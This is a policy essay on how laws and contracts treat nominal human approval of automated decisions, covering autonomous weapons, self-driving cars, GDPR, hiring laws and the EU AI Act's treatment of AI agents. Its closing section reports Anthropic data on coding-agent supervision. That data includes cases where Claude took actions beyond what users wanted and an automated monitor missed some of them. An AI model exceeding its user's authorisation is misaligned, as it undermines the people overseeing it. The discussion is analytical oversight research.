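Suppose an AI model picks targets from video and sends an attack drone whenever an officer taps "approve". The officer sees only a score and has 20 seconds to decide. A year later, the Pentagon loosens its policy and removes the officer. The table assumes that officials treat the model and the drones as one weapon system.

| Clause | With the officer | After the officer is gone |
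|---|---|---|
| Free-standing: no weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely | Allowed | Breach |
| Free-standing: no attacks unless a person has the time and evidence to refuse each target | Breach | Breach |
| Follows current policy: no uses that Pentagon policy forbids | Allowed | Allowed |
| Frozen: all uses must comply with the directive of 25 January 2023 | Allowed | Allowed if the weapon passes the 2023 reviews or qualifies for an exemption |

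A frozen clause protects the company if the government later loosens its policy, but it also preserves every gap in the old text. Here the old text requires a review rather than imposing a ban. If the Pentagon abolished the review, the two sides would have to work out who could still conduct it.

A free-standing limit puts the definition in the contract, so the customer can't change it alone, but the definition may still be a poor one. The first row uses Amodei's public description, and the officer's 20-second tap satisfies it because a human is still in the loop. Anthropic's actual terms say "lethal autonomous warfare", and the company could argue that this phrase covers such a system, but the Pentagon could cite Amodei's description in response. The second row avoids this problem by describing what the officer must be able to do, but it would be the hardest to enforce because the company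 would need to know what was on the officer's screen.

### What NSPM-11 does to a company's leverage

Trump's June memorandum makes any limit of this kind harder to defend. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) reports that the memorandum requires contract clauses ensuring that no company can block the government's use of an AI system, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify" it. The memorandum also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies.

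A company could still propose its own definition of autonomy, but it would struggle to enforce it with software it controls. Read literally, the memorandum would even rule out a classifier that blocks prohibited requests, which is one of OpenAI's main safeguards. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, reads this provision less strictly, as barring interference without the government's knowledge and approval. On that reading, OpenAI could keep the safeguards that the government approves.

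The termination provision is more open to dispute. Refusing one clause in one negotiation is not obviously a "pattern", and a company that never signs has no contract to lose. But a supplier with many government contracts might accept the clause rather than test what "pattern" means, particularly after the Washington ruling.

Michael has said he wants to give all AI suppliers "the same exact terms" so that the Pentagon has backups, according to Fortune (2026). A company with its own definition would then be easy to replace. Its bargaining power would depend on having a model the Pentagon can't get elsewhere, and Anthropic may have had some of that power. The California court noted that the government kept talking with Anthropic about its new Mythos model after calling the company a security risk.

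### The case for leaving the limit to elected officials

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Parnell made a narrower point, writing that the Pentagon would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

There are good reasons for contracts to use the government's definition of autonomy. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If three suppliers defined autonomy in three ways, a commander using all their models would have to follow three sets of rules, perhaps in the same operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Companies are also unreliable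 guardians of the public interest, since a company that adds a limit on principle can drop it for money.

The argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, and weaker against a fixed limit that both sides know before they sign, because the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help it move to another provider.

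The argument also doesn't justify leaving the definition to "Department policy". Appointed officials write that policy and can change it without a vote. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, also holds one of the three posts that must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Nguyen argues that Congress should set the limits and write the revised weapons rules into law. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would then contain a limit that the Pentagon could not remove on its own. That limit would prevent the 20-second approval only if Congress had defined human control well enough to exclude it.

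## What civilian law shows about nominal human roles

Civilian lawmakers have tried to write definitions under which rubber-stamping a system's output does not count as human involvement. Their attempts are useful evidence because a company that wants to avoid a permit usually has to argue its case to a regulator in writing, and someone who loses a loan or a job can go to court. Although a bank clerk and a targeting officer work under very different pressures, both may act on scores they cannot check.

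### How a car gets its level

Most rules on self-driving cars use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving features into six levels, largely by what the person has to do while the feature is on.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drives |
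| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in whenever necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

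Two cars could drive the same route equally well and still have different levels of driving automation, because one manufacturer expects the driver to watch the road and the other does not. SAE International states that its levels are "assigned, rather than measured", that no set of tests can conclusively establish one, and that the manufacturer decides which applies. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver. The level therefore describes the job the manufacturer has given the person, and whether the person is doing that job has to be checked separately.

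SAE International classifies a car by the design the company intends to put into production, much as the US directive relies on how a weapon is "intended" to work. But SAE blocks one obvious way to abuse this approach. A car being developed for Level 4 does not drop to Level 2 during testing just because a test driver has to supervise it. An outsider may have to infer the intended design from the company's plans and publicity, since the car's behaviour won't settle it.

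The document describes itself as a classification that imposes no requirements. Regulators have nevertheless used its levels to decide who needs a permit, so manufacturers have a reason to care which level they assign to their own systems.

### Uber's test cars in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos that it had converted to drive themselves, with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and Uber didn't have one.

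Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that Uber didn't need a permit. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he said that the state's rules covered cars that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". He argued that Uber's cars were not autonomous under those rules because they needed a person to monitor them at all times. He added that the state required no permit for Tesla's Autopilot, which he said worked in the same way.

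The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had written to Uber on the day of the launch. According to the letter, reproduced in *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016), 20 companies already had permits covering 130 vehicles and more than 480 test drivers. A permit holder had to show that it could pay for damage and had trained its drivers. It also had to report collisions and each time someone had to disengage the technology for safety reasons.

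Those conditions show why Uber's argument was weak. The permit system was designed for test cars with a trained person sitting in each one, ready to take over. If that person's presence took a car outside the definition, the rules on test drivers would have applied to almost nobody.

Uber's comparison with Tesla was harder to dismiss. A driver-assistance system and an unfinished self-driving system can do much the same things on the road, and both need a person to catch their mistakes. The best reason to treat them differently, given by SAE International, is their intended purpose. Uber was using the rides to develop a car that would not need the person, whereas a maker of driver assistance can sell a product that still does.

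California's DMV won the argument because it controlled the cars' registrations, and no court ruled on Uber's reading of the law. Lawyers for the state threatened to seek an injunction (Neri and Tigno, 2016, *'Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*). The DMV then revoked the registrations of 16 cars, which ended the test, according to Associated Press' *Uber self-driving cars are coming back to California roads*. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, which had fewer rules, but accepted California's position within three months, as Fortune (2017) reported. It received a permit for two cars, and the state approved 48 people to sit behind the wheel.

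The California DMV also removed a phrase about "monitoring the driving environment" from its testing rules and referred instead to a person supervising how the technology drives (California DMV, 2018). Under the revised rules, a test car is in autonomous mode whether or not somebody is supervising it, so a company can no longer avoid the testing rules by pointing to the supervisor.

A fatal crash in Arizona showed how weak the supervision could be. In March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. One crash doesn't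 establish how well monitoring works in general, but Uber had reduced monitoring without changing how it described the operator's role.

### Tesla's driver in the driver's seat

Tesla has relied on much the same legal wording as Uber, with more success. Its paid ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area uses Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while an employee sits in the driver's seat. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses such services, Tesla (2026) classed the software as Level 2. It cited the state's exclusion for driver-assistance systems that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", as Levandowski had.

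The commission accepts the classification. Pat Tsen, one of its senior officials, said in an interview that Tesla holds the kind of permit a limousine company would get, and that the commission regards the person in the seat as simply the driver. Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is 'not operating an autonomous vehicle service'* (2026), which is very critical of Tesla, reports that Tesla therefore does not have to give the commission data on each trip. Waymo and Zoox, which run driverless cars, must provide this data, including cases where a car gets stuck for more than two minutes. Federal rules still require car makers to report some crashes involving Level 2 systems, but those reports do not cover ordinary trips.

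The label also means Tesla has to keep paying drivers, because a limousine-type permit doesn't allow autonomous rides even with someone at the wheel (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In August, Electrek (2026) reported that the Bay Area cars still had a person in the driver's seat.

Some evidence suggests that these drivers do a real job. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in traffic because they were designed to ask remote staff for confirmation at dark junctions, and the staff could not keep up with the requests. Tesla says its own cars completed every ride that day. Its drivers could see the junction and decide for themselves, whereas an analyst given only a score and a location on a map can do much less. Tesla is describing its own service and a rival's failure, but its explanation is plausible.

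A driver who can see the road may still stop paying attention to it. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that the system remains Level 2 and the driver remains responsible however much of the driving the software does. To find out whether drivers are still supervising the system in practice, a regulator would want to know how often they take over, how quickly they do it, and what would have happened if they hadn't. Tesla claims that drivers have one-seventh as many accidents with the system on, but this figure doesn't separate the software's contribution from the driver's. Because the system is labeled Level 2, Tesla is exempt from regular reporting that could help test whether the label fits.

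JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) argued that an earlier test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software could be Level 4 despite its human driver, because SAE International's classification depends on the design Tesla was aiming for. Tesla can reply that it now sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a product for supervised use. The classification then depends on whether the supervised software is a finished product or a stage in developing a driverless one, and it could reasonably be both.

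Tesla describes its technology differently in different places. When Waymo proposed that California bar Level 2 services from calling themselves "driverless" or a "robotaxi", Tesla objected that existing law already forbids misleading advertising. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after German objections. It kept the name Full Self-Driving in the United States. The Nevada Department of Business and Industry announced in *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) that Tesla could run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" around Las Vegas in its first year. These differences don't prove that the Californian label is wrong, since a company can run a supervised service in one state and a driverless one in another, but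 they make Tesla's production intent harder to determine.

In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), the engineer urged Congress to bring partially automated features under the rules for automated vehicles, which would remove most of the incentive to argue about labels. Tesla and the ride-hailing company Lyft object that Level 2 systems are driver aids, and thousands of people already use them in ordinary cars. If the commission applied its full reporting rules to every such car that carries a paying passenger, the rules would cover many people who are plainly driving.

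The commission has not resolved the issue. It included driver-assistance systems when it opened its current review in August 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers topics such as airports and permit exemptions but not Level 2. It quotes the state's current general definition of an autonomous vehicle, which still depends on whether the technology can drive without a person's "active physical control or monitoring".

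### Decisions made "solely" by machine

European law applies a similar idea to decisions about people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but an organisation relying on consent must still let them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

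If "solely" were read literally, a lender could easily get around it by paying a clerk to click "confirm" after software rejects an application, because the decision would no longer be solely automated.

In their guidelines on Article 22, revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warn that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by "fabricating human involvement". Human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

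The clerk who only clicks "confirm" would clearly fail this test, and so would a reviewer with plenty of time and full authority who could see only the score. A clerk who reads every file and agrees with the machine 99% of the time is harder to judge, because the clerk may have no influence or the machine may usually be right. Under the guidelines, organisations should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage, which gives an investigator some initial evidence.

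### How a credit score became a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide what happens when one company calculates a score and another company acts on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, and a woman whom the court calls OQ. It unfolded in four steps:

1. SCHUFA's software used data about OQ to estimate the probability that she would repay a loan.
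2. SCHUFA sent the score to a bank, and the bank refused her the loan.
3. OQ asked SCHUFA what had gone into the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.
4. The regional data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22.

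On SCHUFA's account, neither company had made a solely automated decision, because SCHUFA only produced the automated score, and the bank, which made the decision, could involve a member of staff.

The Court of Justice rejected this division. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score that significantly affects the person. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case, so the effect was clear. Under the ruling, a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces such a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract.

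The judges also worried about a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would have had no duty under the rules on automated decisions to tell her.

The ruling's test is how much the person who formally decides depends on the machine. By analogy, a recommendation from a targeting program such as Maven would count as the real decision if officers almost always followed it, even if the program could not order a strike. No government has proposed a weapons definition that would count such a recommendation as the decision.

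However, the court did not define "strongly". A lender could ask staff to consider a customer's income and savings as well as the score, and argue that it no longer draws strongly on the score. A regulator could test this by looking at applicants whose score conflicts with the other evidence. Suppose 200 applicants have poor scores but ample savings. If the lender refuses 196 of them, savings have very little effect on its decisions. If it refuses 90, staff are evidently using something besides the score. This test is more informative than the overall rate of agreement between staff and the score, which would also be high if both were usually right.

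### Two reviewers in Kraków

In the Netherlands, Uber made another argument about human involvement, over drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. Its software flagged suspicious activity, but Uber said that specialists in Kraków then investigated and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

As Uber described it, this safeguard was stronger than most. The Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's description in 2021 and concluded that the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge.

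The two courts looked at much the same procedure, but the appeal court expected more proof. It did not hold that two reviewers can never be enough, or establish how the Kraków staff spent their time. Uber lost this point because it had not supplied enough evidence that the review was real. A company with real reviewers should be able to supply such evidence, for example training records, reviewers' notes and cases in which they overruled the software.

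A second signature adds little if both people see the same alert and neither can question it. Two reviewers who each catch half the errors would together miss only a quarter if their mistakes were independent, but when both rely on the same misleading summary, the second may miss everything the first missed.

The burden of proof can matter more than the legal definition. The drivers could not observe Uber's review process, just as an outside investigator cannot observe an armed force's targeting room. The drivers would probably have lost if they had had to prove that the reviewers approved automated decisions without scrutiny. The US directive gives outsiders no way to challenge how a military service classifies its weapon.

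### New York City's threshold

New York City tried to avoid the word "solely" in Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or classifies job candidates and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement. Employers who use such software must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

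"Substantially assist" sounds broad, but the city's rules narrowed it to three situations:

- The employer relies on the software's output alone.
- The output counts for more than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

An employer can design its hiring process to avoid all three. Suppose it weights a software score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a skills test at 30%. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the tool falls outside the law. It may still affect almost as many candidates. Many recruiters don't use formal weights, so an employer may also claim that its staff give the interview more weight.

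Few employers seem to have published the required documents. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched for them from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Finding 18 audits among 391 employers is weaker evidence of evasion than it looks, because nobody knows how many of those employers the law covered. Compliance would be 90% if 20 of them used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did. An employer without an audit may have no such software, use software that falls below the threshold, be ignoring the law, or have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't find. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because they couldn't tell from a missing audit which explanation was right. The law leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them and doesn't require them to publish their reasons.

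Official findings suggest that employers also faced little risk of enforcement. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors called the city's information line with test complaints about hiring software, operators failed to direct three-quarters of the calls to the right department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

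The auditors called these cases potential because they faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. Weak enforcement also makes it less clear whether employers gamed the definition, since an employer that can ignore the law at almost no risk has little reason to redesign its hiring process around a threshold. The absence of audits may therefore be due more to poor enforcement than to clever design, and the published evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

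### Newer wording in Britain, California and Colorado

Lawmakers have since written the human's role into the statutory definition more explicitly. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The clerk's click on "confirm" would not count as meaningful involvement under the Act, just as it would not under the EU guidelines.

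The British law does not list what makes involvement meaningful, so an organisation could argue that a reviewer who reads each file quickly and nearly always agrees with the software is meaningfully involved. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count, so they could close a loophole or lower the standard without a new act. The law also relaxed the restrictions on most solely automated decisions that don't use especially sensitive data, provided the organisation offers safeguards such as human intervention. Organisations therefore have less to gain from pretending that a human decided.

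California's privacy regulator set a more detailed test in its rules on technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a human if a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply from January 2027.

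This is the most useful of the tests for an inspector, who can ask for a training record, look at the reviewer's screen and check who has permission to overrule the software. A recruiter who sees only a score would fail it. But a trained recruiter with a full file and real authority could meet all the conditions and still follow the score almost every time. The rules set no minimum review time and do not require anyone to measure whether the reviewer catches errors. An earlier draft would have covered software that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped this, so a tool can be the main influence on a decision without being covered.

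California's separate rules on workplace discrimination cover systems that merely "facilitate" a human's decision, so an employer cannot take a system outside the definition by adding a human approver. Such a broad definition is easier to justify in discrimination law because employers must not discriminate whether or not they use software.

Colorado has moved furthest from basing its legal test on what the human reviewer does. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. The state delayed that act, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, due to apply from January 2027, covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Software can meet that test by ranking or scoring people for a human who makes the final choice, whether that human's review is careful or nominal.

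Three versions of a hiring process illustrate the difference. In the first, a recruiter sees only a software score and confirms it. In the second, a trained recruiter reads the whole application and can overrule the score but almost never does. In the third, the score makes up 30% of a candidate's total, and two interviewers' ratings make up 35% each. The table shows which versions each law's wording would probably cover.

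| Law | Confirms the score | Reads the file, almost always agrees | Score counts for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the guidelines and SCHUFA | Covered | Disputed | Probably not covered |
| New York City | Covered | Covered if the score outweighs everything else | Not covered |
| Britain | Covered | Disputed | Probably not covered |
| California, privacy rules | Covered | Not covered if the reviewer does the analysis | Not covered |
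| Colorado, from 2027 | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |

A company could also try to get around Colorado's wording by replacing the score with a written summary of each application and arguing that the software only presents information for a person to consider. But a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification could affect the outcome as much as a low score. The company would have to persuade the state's attorney general that the summary had no material influence, which would be difficult if candidates with weak summaries rarely got interviews.

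Colorado could adopt a wide definition partly because its new law places lighter duties on the companies it covers. The 2024 act would have required them to assess their systems' impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The replacement dropped those duties and relies mainly on notices, explanations, and rights to correct data and ask for human review. The right to human review brings back the problem of nominal human roles, because someone has to judge whether the review was genuine.

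## How AI agents are being defined in law and policy

Most hiring and credit laws concern software that produces a score for someone to act on. An AI agent can also carry out the decision. It pursues a goal with limited human direction, taking several steps and using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. Lawmakers and standards bodies are now deciding how to define these agents. As with weapons rules, a company can usually add a person somewhere in the process to try to avoid the definition.

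Suppose a company uses an agent to screen invoices from suppliers and pay them. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the original order, looks for signs of fraud and sends the money. With 400 invoices arriving a day, the company could organise the work in four ways:

1. A clerk approves each payment. At 30 seconds each, this takes three hours and 20 minutes a day.
2. A clerk looks at the day's total for two minutes and approves the whole batch, which works out at 0.3 seconds per invoice.
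3. A manager signs a standing authorisation in January that lets the agent pay any invoice under €5,000 that it judges to be genuine.
4. The company keeps the standing authorisation but splits the agent into four smaller ones. The first reads the invoices, the second scores them for fraud, the third decides which to pay and the fourth sends the money.

The same AI model could make the same payments in all four designs.

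### The wording so far

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. In the Act's preamble, autonomy means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This threshold is so low that a developer can't avoid the definition by adding a human approver. The invoice agent assesses without human help whether an invoice looks genuine, so it is an AI system under the Act in all four designs.

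*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the EU AI Act. But most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and many agents are not in that class. The Act also bans some practices and requires disclosure in some cases, whether or not the system is high-risk.

Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It covers agents that can "independently plan, reason, and take autonomous actions" on someone's behalf, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says the main recommendations include limiting an agent's access to tools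 and setting "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". Fintech News Singapore reports that these checkpoints are especially for irreversible actions such as payments. A company that has a clerk approve each payment is therefore following Singapore's advice, and the framework still covers the agent.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started work on voluntary standards for AI agents. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents as "capable of autonomous actions". The announcement imposes no duties, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the resulting standards to influence what government buyers and financial supervisors ask for, so a loose description could matter more later. If "capable" is read as it was in the weapons talks, the description would cover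 an invoice agent that could pay without a click, even if its owner currently requires one.

A much older American definition appears in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 and in a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Both define an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts "without review or action by an individual", though the federal version counts only review at the time of the action. The label helps companies, so they have little reason to avoid it. A court cannot refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. If lawmakers copied the wording into a rule that imposed duties, a company might escape the rule by having a person approve a batch of 400 payments with one click a day.

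### When the EU treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system is also high-risk if its provider, usually the developer, intends it for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, credit and law enforcement. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover software used only for military targeting.

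The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address nominal human roles by providing that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it does not change what the system is for. Uber could not have used its argument about test drivers under the draft, which also has no equivalent to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.

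Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list. The entry on credit covers only assessments of natural persons (people, not companies) and excludes fraud detection. The invoice agent is therefore not high-risk in any of the four designs, even if nobody ever checks a payment. This makes sense because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company already has good reasons to look after its own money.

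If the company also had the invoice agent score freelancers on reliability and use the scores to decide who gets more work, the agent would probably become high-risk in all four designs, including the one where a clerk checks every payment. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission would treat systems as high-risk if they use reliability measures to rank outside lawyers or allocate delivery slots.

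The draft is less clear about credit scoring for self-employed people. It counts sole traders as natural persons even when they act commercially. But in the example that follows, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A lender could exploit this by labelling everything it knows about a self-employed plumber as business data.

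### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system with a use on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk label if its provider intends it to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
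- prepare for an assessment

Exempt tasks are supposed to have no material influence on the decision. Software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for is exempt because it does not judge the applicants, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it steers the person reading them. A tool that shows an official the relevant law does preparatory work, but one that recommends a decision does not, even though the official makes the final decision in both cases. A provider can point to the human role as evidence that the software's task is minor, but the European Commission says it cannot gain the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

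Exempting small tasks gives developers a reason to split up large ones. In the fourth design, the first agent only turns invoices into structured data, which the Act's preamble gives as an example of a narrow procedural task. The Commission's draft prevents this workaround by assessing split systems, including groups of agents, as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The first agent could keep its exemption only if it were separable and its output did not feed into the ranking of freelancers. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, and scoring someone's reliability is probably profiling.

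The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasoning and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A US military service, by contrast, keeps the record of its classification in its own files. But a provider has to register an exempt system in the EU database only if it accepts that the system has a listed use.

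Disputes about agents are therefore more likely to concern their purpose than the human role. An agent sold for general office work could also rank job applicants. Under the draft, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk unless its provider consistently excluded such uses in its manuals, contracts and advertising. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them.

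Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification, but it also gives providers a way to pass their duties on to customers. If a provider excludes high-risk uses everywhere and a customer uses the agent to sift CVs anyway, the customer legally becomes the provider and takes on the heaviest obligations. Amendments adopted in 2026 require the original provider to help, for example by supplying technical documentation. But a provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so the customer could be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

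### Human oversight as a duty

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

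The EU requires human oversight of covered systems, whereas under the US directive a weapon does not count as autonomous if a human selects its targets. The EU approach removes the incentive to add an approver just to change how a system is classified, but a company could still try to meet the requirement with a nominal approver. The clerk who has two minutes to review 400 payments can stop any of them but has almost no chance of spotting one that should be stopped. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the oversight rules suit agents poorly because people use agents so that they can leave them largely unsupervised.

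The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The guidelines may also change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for adopting a final version, and even that version will not bind the courts.

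The table applies each wording to the four designs of the invoice agent. The results are interpretations of the text, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

| Wording | Approval per payment | Approval per batch | Standing authorisation | Chain of agents | What the label triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI system | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Few duties |
| EU: high-risk, if it only pays suppliers | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Oversight and other duties from December 2027 |
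| EU: high-risk, if it also ranks freelancers | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered as a whole | The same duties |
| Singapore: agentic AI | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered as a whole | Advice, including approval of payments |
| NIST: capable of autonomous actions | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered as a whole | Nothing binding |
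| E-SIGN: electronic agent | Probably not covered | Unclear | Covered | Covered | Help in enforcing contracts |

Only the E-SIGN wording clearly depends on whether a person reviews the action. The EU's high-risk category depends on what the agent is for, so the company can change whether the agent counts as high-risk by changing its job, but not by changing where the clerk fits in the process.

### How people supervise coding agents

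Singapore's checkpoints and the EU's oversight duty both rely on the person in charge paying attention. Much of the public data on whether people do comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, where users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run a command. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

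A reviewer's approval rate does not prove whether the review is careful. If 10 of every 1,000 invoices are fraudulent, a perfect clerk would refuse those 10 and approve 99%, while a clerk who caught only one would approve 99.9%. A clerk could also lower the rate by refusing invoices at random, without checking them.

The rate also depends on which requests reach a person. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests. The 97% excludes this unreviewed work, so it could make supervision look worse or better than it is.

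Experienced users skip approvals most, but they also interrupt the agent more, so people who skip approvals are not necessarily careless. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the difference may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves once they know the product.

Planting a known error measures attention more directly. In Anthropic's test, testers refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while the company's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89%. The software stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the software had let through, so combining their refusals with the software's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

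The software did less well on more realistic cases. In an earlier test, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the planted-command test, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. An AI model also graded the sessions.

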